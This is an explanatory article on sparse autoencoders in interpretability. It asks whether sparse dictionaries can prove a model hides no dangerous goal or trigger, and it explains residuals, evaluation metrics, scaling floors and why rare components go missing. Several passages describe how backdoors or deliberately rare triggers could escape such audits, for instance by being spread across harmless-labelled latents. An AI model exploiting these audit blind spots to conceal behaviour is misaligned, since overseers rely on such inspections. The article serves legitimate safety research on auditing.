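# Can sparse dictionaries of neural network activations show that nothing safety-relevant is hidden?

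## What is a sparse dictionary, and what would make its explanation complete?

A sparse dictionary is a large learned set of directions that lets a researcher rewrite a neural network's internal activations as sums of just a few directions. Ideally, each direction stands for one concept that a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, Arabic script or a security flaw in computer code. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain trained networks by studying their insides, usually learn the dictionary with a small auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The technique builds on decades of work in sparse coding, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out.

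People who audit AI systems for safety are especially interested in such a list because tests show only how a model behaved on those tests. A list of everything the model represents might support the stronger claim that it contains no concealed goal and no trigger that a rare input would activate. That claim requires the list to be complete. In practice, a dictionary rebuilds each activation only approximately, leaving an error called the residual, and even a dictionary with no residual can list the wrong things.

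### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a vector of numbers for the token, and that vector is the activation. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the layers communicate through the residual stream, a running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. (The name has nothing to do with the residual of a dictionary.)

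Reading an activation one number, or neuron, at a time mostly fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. In the small one-layer language model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), one neuron responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A direction in the space of activations, which combines many neurons in fixed proportions, is often a better unit. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear when each concept has its own direction and the activation is the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its strength. The concepts may still be complicated functions of the text, because only the last step, from strengths to activation, has to be simple addition.

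Researchers use the word "feature" both for what the model represents and for what the dictionary lists. An audit depends on whether the two match, so they need separate names here. A component is something the model itself represents or uses, and a latent is an entry in the dictionary. A component may have no corresponding latent, and vice versa.

The dictionary needs more directions than the activation has numbers because a network can represent more components than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. A space of $m$ dimensions holds only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it holds far more that are nearly perpendicular, and the network uses these to represent the extra components. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in tiny networks that had to compress five components into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five were active most of the time, the network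 kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each was active only rarely, the network represented more of them, along overlapping directions. This overlap causes interference, because a reading along one direction also picks up part of any active component whose direction overlaps with it. If components are seldom active together, there is little interference, and a simple nonlinearity (the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero) can filter out much of the noise.

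The number of components a layer holds therefore depends on how one reads them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes this dependence in its definition of superposition, under which the components' directions must overlap and a decoder of a stated kind must recover each component to a stated tolerance. In its example, two components share a single dimension. As the components become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each one's variance unexplained. An auditor using a linear decoder would count one poorly recovered component instead of two.

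### The sparse autoencoder and its residual

An SAE rewrites the activation $x$ of one token as

$$x = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} z_i d_i + e .$$

Here $b$ is a fixed offset, $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, and $z_i \ge 0$ is that latent's strength on this token. The number of latents $F$ usually exceeds the dimension of $x$. Bricken and colleagues used up to 131,072 latents for a layer of 512 neurons. Nearly all the $z_i$ are zero on any given token. The first two terms form the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The residual, $e = x - \hat{x}$, is a vector whose length and direction change from token to token.

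The SAE computes the strengths with an encoder, one linear map followed by a ReLU: $z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i)$. Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and the offset together. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to the middle of the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model of the company Anthropic, training minimises

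$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\, \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \|d_i\| \,\Big].$$

The first term is the squared length of the residual. The second, an L1 penalty, grows with the total strength of the active latents, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. The factor $\|d_i\|$ prevents the SAE from lowering the penalty by making every $z_i$ tiny and every $d_i$ long to compensate. A common alternative replaces the penalty with a top-k rule. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the others to zero, and training minimises the squared error alone.

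Under either rule the SAE leaves some residual, because it gives up accuracy to get a short description. The objective rewards short, accurate sums of vectors, and has no term for meaning or for what later layers do with the activation. People or other language models label the latents afterwards by reading the texts on which each one is active.

Bricken and colleagues chose this rather weak algorithm partly on purpose. Recovering sparse strengths exactly is NP-hard in the worst case, so the network is certainly not doing it, and they worried that a stronger method might find structure the network itself cannot access. That worry is sensible for scientific description, but an audit has the opposite priority. A latent for something the model never uses wastes some of the auditor's time, while a component without a latent defeats the purpose of the audit.

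### A dictionary with one direction missing

A case small enough to work by hand shows what a missing direction does. Let the activation have two numbers, and let the model use three components, with directions

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = (0, 1), \qquad d_3 = (0.6, 0.8).$$

Each has length 1. Suppose the SAE has learned $d_1$ and $d_2$ but has no latent for $d_3$. Suppose also that the offset is zero and the encoder always finds the best strengths. When only component 3 is active, at strength 1, $x = (0.6, 0.8)$.

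Take first a top-k rule with $k = 1$. Using $d_1$ at strength 0.6 leaves $(0, 0.8)$, with squared length 0.64. Using $d_2$ at strength 0.8 leaves $(0.6, 0)$, with squared length 0.36, which is better. So the SAE reports that component 2 is active, which is false, and the residual is

$$e = (0.6, 0.8) - 0.8\,(0, 1) = (0.6, 0).$$

The residual has 36% of the activation's squared length. It points along $d_1$, the direction of an inactive component, rather than along the missing direction, because the reconstruction already includes part of the missing direction.

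With $k = 2$ the SAE can use both latents, and $0.6\,d_1 + 0.8\,d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ exactly, so the residual is zero. The model still has its third component, but the dictionary describes it as a blend of the other two. If the dictionary had contained $d_3$, the L1 penalty would have been lower for using it, since one latent at strength 1 has a smaller total strength than two latents totalling 1.4. But a preference for short descriptions only affects the choice among directions that the dictionary has. Three directions in two dimensions must overlap heavily, while overlaps in thousands of dimensions can be slight, but the extra dimensions do not make an absorbed component show up in the residual.

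### The usual measures

Researchers usually describe an SAE with three numbers. One is the average count of active latents per token, often written L0, which says how short the descriptions are. Another is the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an SAE that does no better than always answering with the mean. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues reported fewer than 300 active latents per token and at least 65% of the variance explained, hence an FVU of at most 0.35.

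The remaining number asks what the reconstruction does to the model. One runs the spliced model, in which the reconstruction replaces the activation at one layer, and measures its loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions of the next token. The loss recovered compares this with the original model and with an ablated model, where a constant (usually zero or the mean) replaces the same activation:

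$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the spliced loss is 2.2 and the ablated loss is 10.0. Then the loss recovered is 7.8/8.0, or 97.5%. This figure looks reassuring partly because ablating a whole layer raises the loss so much, which makes the denominator large. Training on ten times as many tokens might reduce the loss by less than the 0.2 that the splice adds.

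All of these are averages, so a rare failure barely changes them. In the toy example, suppose that each token activates one component at strength 1, and that one token in 10,000 activates component 3 while the rest are split evenly between components 1 and 2. With $k = 1$ as before, the mean squared residual is 0.36/10,000 and the variance is close to 0.5, so the FVU is about 0.00007. This SAE explains more than 99.99% of the variance even though it has no entry for one of the model's three components.

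Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of dictionary quality and did not find a satisfactory one. An information-theoretic score failed because it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. They relied instead on inspecting latents by eye, how often latents fire, reconstruction error, and toy models with known answers. Two common later measures are how well a verbal description predicts when a latent is active, and how an edit along the latent's direction changes the model's output. Shi and colleagues cite experiments by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained SAEs on several evaluations of this kind. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary has found the model's own components, and even weaker evidence that it has found all of them.

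### The hope of enumerating everything

The safety argument for sparse dictionaries predates most of them. Elhage and colleagues wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone. They proposed identifying every feature, which would give a "universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation". One could then check each feature, and the connections among features, and conclude that a dangerous mechanism does not exist. A full list would cover what they called "unknown unknowns", the dangers nobody had thought to name. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one concept, cannot do this because somebody has to name the concept first.

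They added that a useful audit would show something subtler than the absence of a "deception" feature, because a model that understands the world has to represent deception in order to read a crime novel. It might show, for example, that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, which are groups of components whose connections carry out some computation. Showing this would require both the list of components and an account of how the model uses them.

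Sparse autoencoders became the practical tool for this programme. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) calls the idea "enumerative safety", crediting Elhage and colleagues. It describes a guarantee against dangerous behaviour as an ambitious dream and claims to take only a step towards it. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) explains that safety requires claims that a model will never do something, whereas machine learning normally deals in expected values over a distribution of inputs. He suggests that enumerating over a complete set of features might cover all of the model's behaviour "in some sense", but calls this vague and highly speculative.

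One crux is whether a complete list of features exists. If part of what a model does can't be described in terms of features, no list of them will cover it, however long. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, although they leaned towards the first view because they found similar latents in separately trained models. The essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that weaker versions of the hypotheses behind this work are probably true and the strong ones probably untrue. It also expresses doubt that checking every feature is a good strategy if the strong version is false.

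Another difficulty is that the researcher chooses how many latents an SAE has. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the same activations. None of these numbers is an estimate of how many components the model has. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they stayed inactive over a sample of ten million tokens. Barez and colleagues still list incompleteness among the field's open problems in 2026.

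### Three meanings of "complete"

Calling a dictionary complete could mean any of three things. Reconstruction completeness means that the residual is zero or within a stated bound, $\|e\| \le \varepsilon$. Behavioural completeness means that the latents suffice to keep the spliced model's outputs within a stated error of the original's. Concept coverage means that every safety-relevant component has a correctly labelled latent.

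A dictionary can usually be complete in one of these senses without being complete in another. The toy dictionary with $k = 2$ has complete reconstruction and behaviour but not coverage: it leaves no residual when component 3 is active, so its spliced model behaves exactly like the original, yet it has no latent for component 3. Conversely, a dictionary could have a well-labelled latent for every dangerous component and still leave a large residual made of punctuation habits and noise. The size of the residual also does not by itself determine how much the splice changes the outputs, because later layers may ignore the directions of a large residual and be very sensitive to the direction of a small one.

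An audit for hidden goals or triggers needs concept coverage because the auditor is trying to conclude that something is absent. The auditor reasons that if the model had such a component, the dictionary would have a latent for it and the latent's label would reveal it, so if no label does, the model has no such component. Neither a small residual nor a faithful spliced model directly supports any of these steps. For example, two latents with harmless-sounding labels might jointly carry a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off). The spliced model would then reproduce the backdoor, but the labels would not reveal it to the auditor.

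A latent's label can be accurate when the latent fires, yet the latent may not fire on all the text that fits the label. Bricken and colleagues examined one latent for Arabic script in detail. Arabic makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active, so the label is mostly right when the latent fires. But in the examples they inspected, the latent did not fire on the Arabic prefix for "the", where another latent fired instead. Templeton and colleagues, working on a far larger model, found it harder to measure how reliably a latent fires on text that fits its label than how often the label is right when the latent fires. The harder measurement is the one an auditor needs when treating a latent's inactivity as evidence of safety. If a deception latent never fired, that is reassuring only if the latent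 fires whenever the model's deception component is active.

Coverage is also a claim about all components and all inputs, which the standard measures cannot establish even in principle because they are means over a sample of tokens. A component that is inactive on every token in the sample contributes exactly zero to each measure, whether or not the dictionary has a latent for it. Such rarity is ordinary. Elhage and colleagues observe that language models know about people of only modest public standing, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens, and a trigger deliberately chosen to be hard to find could be arbitrarily rarer. Training the SAE has the same limitation, since an objective averaged over tokens gives no reward for representing a direction that is inactive on all of those tokens. An auditor therefore has to account for three things: what the dictionary fails to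 reconstruct, what it reconstructs under the wrong label, and what the tested inputs never activate. Elhage and colleagues recognized the third problem in 2022, when they wrote that useful statements about safety need mechanistic accounts that hold across the full distribution of inputs and outside it.

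## How much of the activation do dictionaries leave unexplained?

In published figures, recent open dictionaries leave from about 1% to about a third of the activations' variance unexplained. The range is due partly to differences in the model, the layer and the number of latents allowed per token, and partly to different ways of computing the percentage. The residual is easy to measure because it doesn't require judging a label or guessing a trigger.

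### Recent open dictionaries

Two teams released dictionaries for Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the instruction-tuned versions. For the smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, they used about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and aimed for 80 or 160 active latents per token. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with about 32,000 to 128,000 latents and a top-k rule that keeps 50 or 100 of them active per token.

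Residuals vary widely even within this family. On a set of logic questions, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports an FVU of about 0.01 to 0.03 in layers 20 to 24 of Qwen3-1.7B, but 0.07 to 0.18 in layers 2 to 7. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) reports a reconstruction error of about 34% for a Qwen-Scope dictionary with 65,536 latents, 100 of them active, on layer 31 of the larger Qwen3-8B. That layer was selected from four on the basis of reconstruction error. The same paper reports about 14% for dictionaries of 16,384 latents on two of Google's Gemma 3 models.

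Those dictionaries belong to Gemma Scope 2, one of the largest open collections, which Google DeepMind (2025) released partly to help researchers audit AI agents. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of five models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The SAEs have about 16,000 to a million latents, with targets of 10 to 150 active per token. McDougall and colleagues found that reconstruction improves with more latents and with more active ones.

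A low FVU therefore means little unless we know how many latents were active. The *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas* includes a dictionary that explains 97.2% of the variance at layer 8, but it uses an average of 1,151 active latents to reconstruct an activation of 1,536 numbers. Any 1,536 independent directions can reconstruct such an activation exactly if their strengths can be negative, so using 1,151 latents hardly simplifies it. The Atlas is one person's release for a newer Gemma model, so it is weaker evidence than the other sources.

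The percentages also depend on how error is measured. An error of 34% of the activation's length is only about 12% of its squared length, so a "reconstruction error" is hard to compare with an FVU unless both use squares. A few enormous activations can affect the figure even more. Suppose one token in 1,000 has a squared distance from the mean 10,000 times the typical one. These rare tokens then supply about 90% of the variance. An SAE that reconstructs them perfectly and leaves 30% of every other token unexplained would have an FVU below 0.03. An SAE that reconstructs them badly would have a high FVU even if it reconstructs every other token well.

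The Qwen Team found such outliers, activations of extreme length, most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token of a text, and dropped them when training its SAEs. McDougall and colleagues' evaluation excludes the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. An auditor comparing figures for two dictionaries should first check that they cover the same kinds of token.

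### Why equal residuals can cost different amounts of performance

The spliced model's loss measures something different from variance explained. He et al. found that raising the number of active latents from 80 to 160 barely changed the variance explained but generally improved the spliced model's performance. The extra latents seem to affect performance even though they explain little additional variance.

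The effect of a splice on performance also depends on where it is made. Each layer of a transformer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP sublayer, which processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream. In Qwen3-4B, He and colleagues' dictionaries explained notably less variance for the outputs of the middle MLP sublayers than for attention outputs, yet splicing in the MLP reconstructions preserved performance better. In Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues found roughly the same FVU for attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, but loss rose consistently more when they spliced the residual stream. A likely reason is that a residual stream splice replaces everything the earlier layers have written, while a sublayer splice replaces only that sublayer's output. The two groups rank the attention outputs differently,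 but they also read them at different points, McDougall and colleagues before the sublayer's last linear map and He and colleagues after it.

Even at a single place, the two measures can disagree, because later layers need not use the directions with the most variance. Suppose an activation consists of two uncorrelated numbers with variances 9 and 1, and later layers use only the second. A dictionary that loses the second number entirely has an FVU of 0.1 and ruins the model's predictions. A dictionary that keeps the second number but loses one ninth of the variance of the first also has an FVU of 0.1, yet splicing it in leaves the predictions unchanged.

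*ReSAE* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder (SAE) variant that first removes part of each activation, then learns a dictionary for the remainder, which leaves fewer near-duplicate directions. These SAEs reconstruct less of the original activation than ordinary ones but recover more of the model's loss. So a team that selects dictionaries by variance explained could reject the one that better preserves the model's behavior.

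### The floor in the scaling law

If more latents always reduced the residual towards zero, an auditor could at least hope to buy completeness with computing power. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how the mean squared residual falls as the number of latents $F$ grows. As Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, recount, the best fit was a power law plus a constant:

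$$\mathrm{MSE}(F) \approx A F^{-\alpha} + C .$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but $C$ does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first term is 0.20 at 16,000 latents, $\alpha = 0.25$ and $C = 0.10$. Multiplying the number of latents by 16 halves the first term. The total falls from 0.30 at 16,000 latents to 0.20 at 256,000, 0.15 at about 4 million and 0.125 at about 65 million, and it stays above 0.10 however large the dictionary gets.

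Gao and colleagues guessed that the constant might come from structure denser than ordinary sparse components, such as Gaussian noise. Such noise spreads over all the dimensions of the activation, so a sum of a few dozen directions can remove only a little of it, however large the dictionary is. The constant is still an extrapolation from the dictionary sizes people have trained, and a vastly larger dictionary might not follow the fitted curve. It also describes dictionaries that are limited to a certain number of latents per token, and the Gemma 4 example shows how far the residual can fall when that limit is loose.

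Gao and colleagues also proposed a more informative way to express the spliced model's loss, as the compute needed to train an ordinary model to the same loss. For an SAE with 16 million latents spliced into OpenAI's GPT-4, this was about 10% of GPT-4's training compute. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites this result among the failures of SAEs.

This sounds much worse than a typical figure for loss recovered, because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. In the earlier example, a splice that raised the loss from 2.0 to 2.2 recovered 97.5%. Suppose the loss of a well-trained model is proportional to $C_{\text{train}}^{-0.05}$, where $C_{\text{train}}$ is its training compute. A loss of 2.2 then corresponds to $(2.2/2.0)^{-20}$, or about 15%, of the original model's training compute.

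The compute equivalent is the better measure of how much ability the residual carries, but it is still an average over tokens. It doesn't show which abilities are lost, and an auditor would want to know that. A model trained with a tenth of the compute is worse at most things, whereas a spliced GPT-4 might keep most of its abilities and lose a few completely.

Newer SAEs have slightly improved the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy. Many now use JumpReLU, an activation function that gives each latent its own learned threshold for becoming active. But McDougall and colleagues still list as open problems how to measure what SAEs miss and how much it matters in practice. They also ask whether anyone can find a "dark matter" of truly nonlinear features, a term that comes from earlier attempts to decompose the residual, the part of the activation that SAEs fail to reconstruct.

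### Splitting the residual in two

Engels and colleagues made the most detailed of these attempts. They used released dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They ran each model on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and kept only the tokens after position 200, since SAEs reconstruct earlier tokens more easily. This gave them about 247,000 activations. They fitted their regressions on 150,000 of these and scored them on the rest.

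Their first regression predicts the squared length of the residual from the activation. This single linear readout accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in squared length across most settings, and over 90% in their headline result, whereas one might expect a good dictionary to leave something close to random noise, with an unpredictable length. Predictability was lower in the first few layers and the last few. Token identity, activation length and the model's loss on the token all predicted the residual's length much less well, except in the earliest layers, where token identity did better.

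They then predicted the whole residual vector with a linear map from the activation,

$$e = (Bx + c) + e_{\text{non}},$$

where the matrix $B$ and the offset $c$ minimise the squared length of what remains. The term in brackets is the linear part of the residual, and $e_{\text{non}}$ is what they call the nonlinear part. The linear part accounted for about half of the residual's variance in the headline result and for 15% to 72% across dictionaries. It might have been a trivial correction, because the reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations and a map that merely stretched them would help. But such a correction would point along the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, and the actual predictions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5.

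In the middle layers, enlarging the dictionary at a fixed number of active latents reduced the linear part, while the nonlinear part remained a roughly constant share of the activations' variance across dictionaries that differed in size by orders of magnitude. In some other layers, the nonlinear part also fell somewhat. The nonlinear part may therefore explain some of the constant in the scaling law, but not all of it. When Engels and colleagues extrapolated both trends, the total residual levelled off above the nonlinear part, so some linear error would remain even in enormous dictionaries.

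Larger SAEs also have high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by the same constant gave a good prediction of a larger SAE's squared error on that token, although the prediction weakened as the difference in size grew.

### Testing the nonlinear part

Engels and colleagues suspected that the linear part contains components the SAE has not yet learned and that the nonlinear part contains few of them. They tested this in three ways.

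One test again used a linear readout to predict squared length. If a vector is a sum of nearly perpendicular components, its squared length is close to the sum of their squared strengths, so a linear readout should predict it fairly well. The predictions were almost perfect for whole activations. Across 329 SAEs, they were notably worse for the nonlinear part of the residual than for the linear part.

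In another test, they took a Gemma 2 9B dictionary whose residual divides into linear and nonlinear parts of about equal size, and trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left about 59% of its target's variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part. Its latents were also about five percentage points less interpretable, judged by how well another language model could use a verbal description of each latent to predict when it fires. Both differences are in the expected direction but small. Since the SAE trained on the linear part still left more than half of its target unexplained, that part is hardly a set of clean components that a larger dictionary would capture.

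They also added each part separately back to the reconstruction and ran the model with the result spliced in. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps slightly more from the linear part. The nonlinear part therefore affects the model's performance, so we can't treat that share of the residual as harmless noise.

Engels and colleagues tried two ways to shrink the unexplained part, with limited success. They first kept the SAE's directions but replaced its weak encoder with gradient pursuit, a step-by-step search for the best few latents on each token. This lowered the total FVU by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so a poor choice of latents is unlikely to be the cause. They then tried to predict the residual at one layer from SAE reconstructions of the parts of the model that feed into that layer. These reconstructions explained 6%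 to 10% of the whole residual and 4% to 14% of the nonlinear part.

In another regression, the SAE's own reconstruction $\hat{x}$ predicted about 50% of the nonlinear part of the error, $e_{\text{non}} = x - \hat{x} - (Bx + c)$. Engels and colleagues warn that this result may be misleading because $e_{\text{non}}$ contains $\hat{x}$ by definition.

### Predicting a residual without interpreting it

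The linear part should count as unexplained, along with the nonlinear part, because the regression takes as input the same activation the dictionary was supposed to explain. A map that copied the activation would predict it perfectly without interpreting any of it.

Take again the toy dictionary with latents along $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, one of them active per token, and none for the model's third direction, $(0.6, 0.8)$. When each token activates one component at strength 1, the residual is zero for the first two components and $(0.6, 0)$ for the third. The map

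$$e = \big(1.5\,(x_1 + x_2 - 1),\; 0\big)$$

predicts every one of these residuals exactly. Someone reading the prediction would nevertheless see only an extra amount of the first component, with no sign that a third one exists.

If the strengths vary from token to token, the map above stops working, and no other linear map with an offset predicts every residual correctly. Part of the residual then counts as nonlinear, even though the missing component is still the same ordinary direction. The label "nonlinear" therefore describes how the residual relates to the activation. A large nonlinear part does not show that the model has nonlinear components or that the dictionary has found all the linear ones.

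The distinction matters in practice because a designer can lower the reported residual by adding an uninterpreted linear path. Engels and colleagues suggest trying a "dense side channel" to carry the subspaces SAEs fail to learn. McDougall and colleagues already do something similar in transcoders, a relative of SAEs that predicts an MLP sublayer's output from its input. They add a direct linear connection from input to output, which lowers the FVU at a given sparsity. The connection may well capture what the sublayer does more faithfully, but it has no latents to label, so an audit should count whatever passes through it as unexplained.

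### Dictionaries for one domain

Perhaps a general dictionary leaves so much unexplained because it has to cover everything. With a fixed number of latents, training favours common patterns, and even the large dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet missed rare concepts. O'Neill and colleagues therefore trained SAEs only on medical text, using about 195,000 questions and answers, or roughly 50 million tokens. They trained them on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, with 16,000 to about a million latents for the larger model. They then compared these SAEs with the general-purpose dictionaries of the original Gemma Scope.

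The medical SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more variance at every sparsity level tested and recovered more of the model's loss. If these are percentage points, a dictionary that left 35% of the variance unexplained would now leave 15% to 20%. The medical SAEs' latents also tended to respond to clinical subjects, such as infectious mononucleosis or taste sensations, while Gemma Scope's latents on the same kind of text frequently responded to words such as "often" and "used".

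Some of the gain probably comes from an easier task. O'Neill and colleagues put all their examples into one format, partly so that the SAE would not need to use latents for the structure of the text. Medical exam questions in a standard layout vary less than general text, and a dictionary that fits them well may fit other text poorly.

A linear map predicted less of the medical SAEs' residual, from which O'Neill and colleagues infer that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features its domain requires. This is weak evidence that nothing is missing, because the toy example shows that a missing linear component can leave a residual that a linear map predicts poorly. The residual was smaller but not zero, and its contents remained unidentified.

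Training a dictionary on a single domain helps an audit most when the auditors already know which domain matters. A team worried about advice on dangerous pathogens could train a dictionary on biology and reconstruct activations in that domain more closely. Auditors searching for an unknown trigger don't know which domain to choose, and there is no reason to expect a dictionary trained on medical questions to have a latent for a trigger that appears only in computer code.

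## What kinds of components are left in the residual?

The usual reason for a missing latent is that the component is too rare or too weak in the SAE's training text to earn one. The training objective makes this precise. Suppose a component has size $a$ on a fraction $p$ of the training tokens and is absent from the rest, and its direction is perpendicular to all the others. Without a latent, it adds $a^2$ to the squared residual whenever it is active. With a latent at strength $z$, the cost is $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the L1 penalty. Let $\mu$ stand for $\lambda/2$. The best strength is then $a - \mu$, and the latent lowers the average loss by about

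$$p\,(a-\mu)^2 \quad \text{if } a > \mu, \text{ and by nothing otherwise.}$$

With $\mu = 0.1$, using a latent for a component of size 1 that appears on 1% of tokens lowers the loss by 0.0081. If the same component appears on one token in a million, the loss falls by only 0.00000081. An SAE with a limited number of latents therefore lowers its loss more by using them for common, strong components. Using a latent for a component smaller than $\mu$ doesn't lower the loss at all, however common the component is.

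Components that have latents also contribute to the residual, because their best strength is lower than the true one by $\mu$. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, checked this on an SAE for OpenAI's GPT-2 small. Half the penalty weight was about 2.32 for a typical token, and the part of the residual along an active latent's direction had a median of 2.38, very close to the prediction. So some of an L1-trained SAE's residual is the unreconstructed part of components already in the dictionary. A top-k rule doesn't cause this shrinkage because it has no penalty.

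### Rare concepts

Templeton and colleagues tested how completely their dictionaries cover families of concepts. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active latents on its last token. Sonnet then described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept.

Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. Yet the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary, which has 34 million latents. That dictionary has eleven latents for aspects of San Francisco, while the smallest has one. Some of the extra latents in a larger dictionary therefore divide concepts that a smaller one already had. Others, such as a group of earthquake latents, represent new concepts with no counterpart in the smallest dictionary.

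*Scaling Monosemanticity* measured how a concept's frequency affects whether a dictionary contains it, using between 100 and 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary had an even chance of containing a concept whose frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those that ever fire). The largest dictionary has only about 12 million live latents, so its threshold is a little under one occurrence per 12 million tokens. It has 32 times as many latents as the smallest dictionary but only about 11 times as many live ones, so the threshold fell by a factor of about 11. If this trend holds, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents, and the training data would have to grow in proportion.

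It is unclear whether SAEs miss a concept because it is rare in their own training data or because it is rare in the model's. The SAEs were trained on text very similar to Sonnet's training data, so a concept that was rare in one was also rare in the other, and Sonnet may represent it only weakly. A deliberately trained backdoor could be an exception, since the model might represent its trigger strongly even though the trigger never appears in the SAEs' training text.

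A concept without its own latent also isn't necessarily in the residual. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Their test can't distinguish a borough that the dictionary represents with such a combination from one that it fails to reconstruct. It could also miss a borough latent that was only the sixth most active. The 60% is therefore good evidence that the list of latents is incomplete, but it doesn't measure how much of the gap is in the residual.

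### What an optimal dictionary may leave out

Training an SAE better without making it larger may not stop it from omitting components. Dorrell studied the ideal case, in which the directions and strengths minimise the L1 objective exactly and are not limited by an encoder, and found that even this dictionary can leave components out.

Let $u$ be the direction of a missing component, with length 1. Let $s$ be its strength minus its average strength, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of $s$. If the dictionary is optimal, the direction $d_i$ of every latent satisfies

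$$\mu \min_{z_i = 0} s \;\le\; -\sigma^2 \cos(d_i, u) \;\le\; \mu \max_{z_i = 0} s ,$$

where the minimum and maximum run over the training tokens on which latent $i$ is off. The more widely the missing component varies while the latent is off, the more cosines the condition allows. A component that varies widely while each latent is off can therefore stay in the residual.

Take $\mu = 0.1$ and a missing component of size 1 that is present on 1% of inputs. Its average strength is 0.01, so $s$ is 0.99 when it is present and −0.01 when it is absent, and $\sigma^2 = 0.0099$. Suppose that each latent is off on at least one input of each kind. The condition becomes

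$$-0.001 \;\le\; -0.0099 \cos(d_i,u) \;\le\; 0.099 ,$$

which allows any cosine from −10 to about 0.101. No cosine is below −1, so only the upper limit matters. The dictionary can omit the component as long as no latent's direction has a cosine above about 0.1 with it.

The limit arises because a latent turns on only if doing so reduces the squared error by more than it increases the penalty. If a latent had a cosine of 0.3 with the missing direction, turning it on slightly when the component is present would reduce the squared error by about 0.6 per unit of strength and increase the penalty by only 0.2, so the latent would start firing on the component. At a cosine of 0.05, the error falls by only about 0.1 per unit, so the latent stays off.

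A cosine below 0.1 is easy to achieve in a high-dimensional space. Among 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the one closest to a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.07 with it. Learned directions aren't random, but an optimal dictionary could probably still omit many components. For a component that is either present or absent, with frequency $p$ and size $a$, the upper limit on the cosine is $\mu/((1-p)a)$. This limit hardly changes between a frequency of 1% and one in a million, but it drops to about 0.02 for a component of size 5, so strong components are harder to leave out.

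That condition assumes a fixed number of latents. Dorrell also found that adding a latent doesn't help once the residual on every training token has length at most $\mu$. A new latent pointing along a residual of length $r$ at first reduces the squared error by $2r$ per unit of strength and increases the penalty by $2\mu$, so it helps only if $r > \mu$. The component of size 1 in the example would get a latent if one were available. A component of size 0.05, alone in the residual, would never get one, so an auditor can't expose everything by widening the dictionary while keeping the same penalty.

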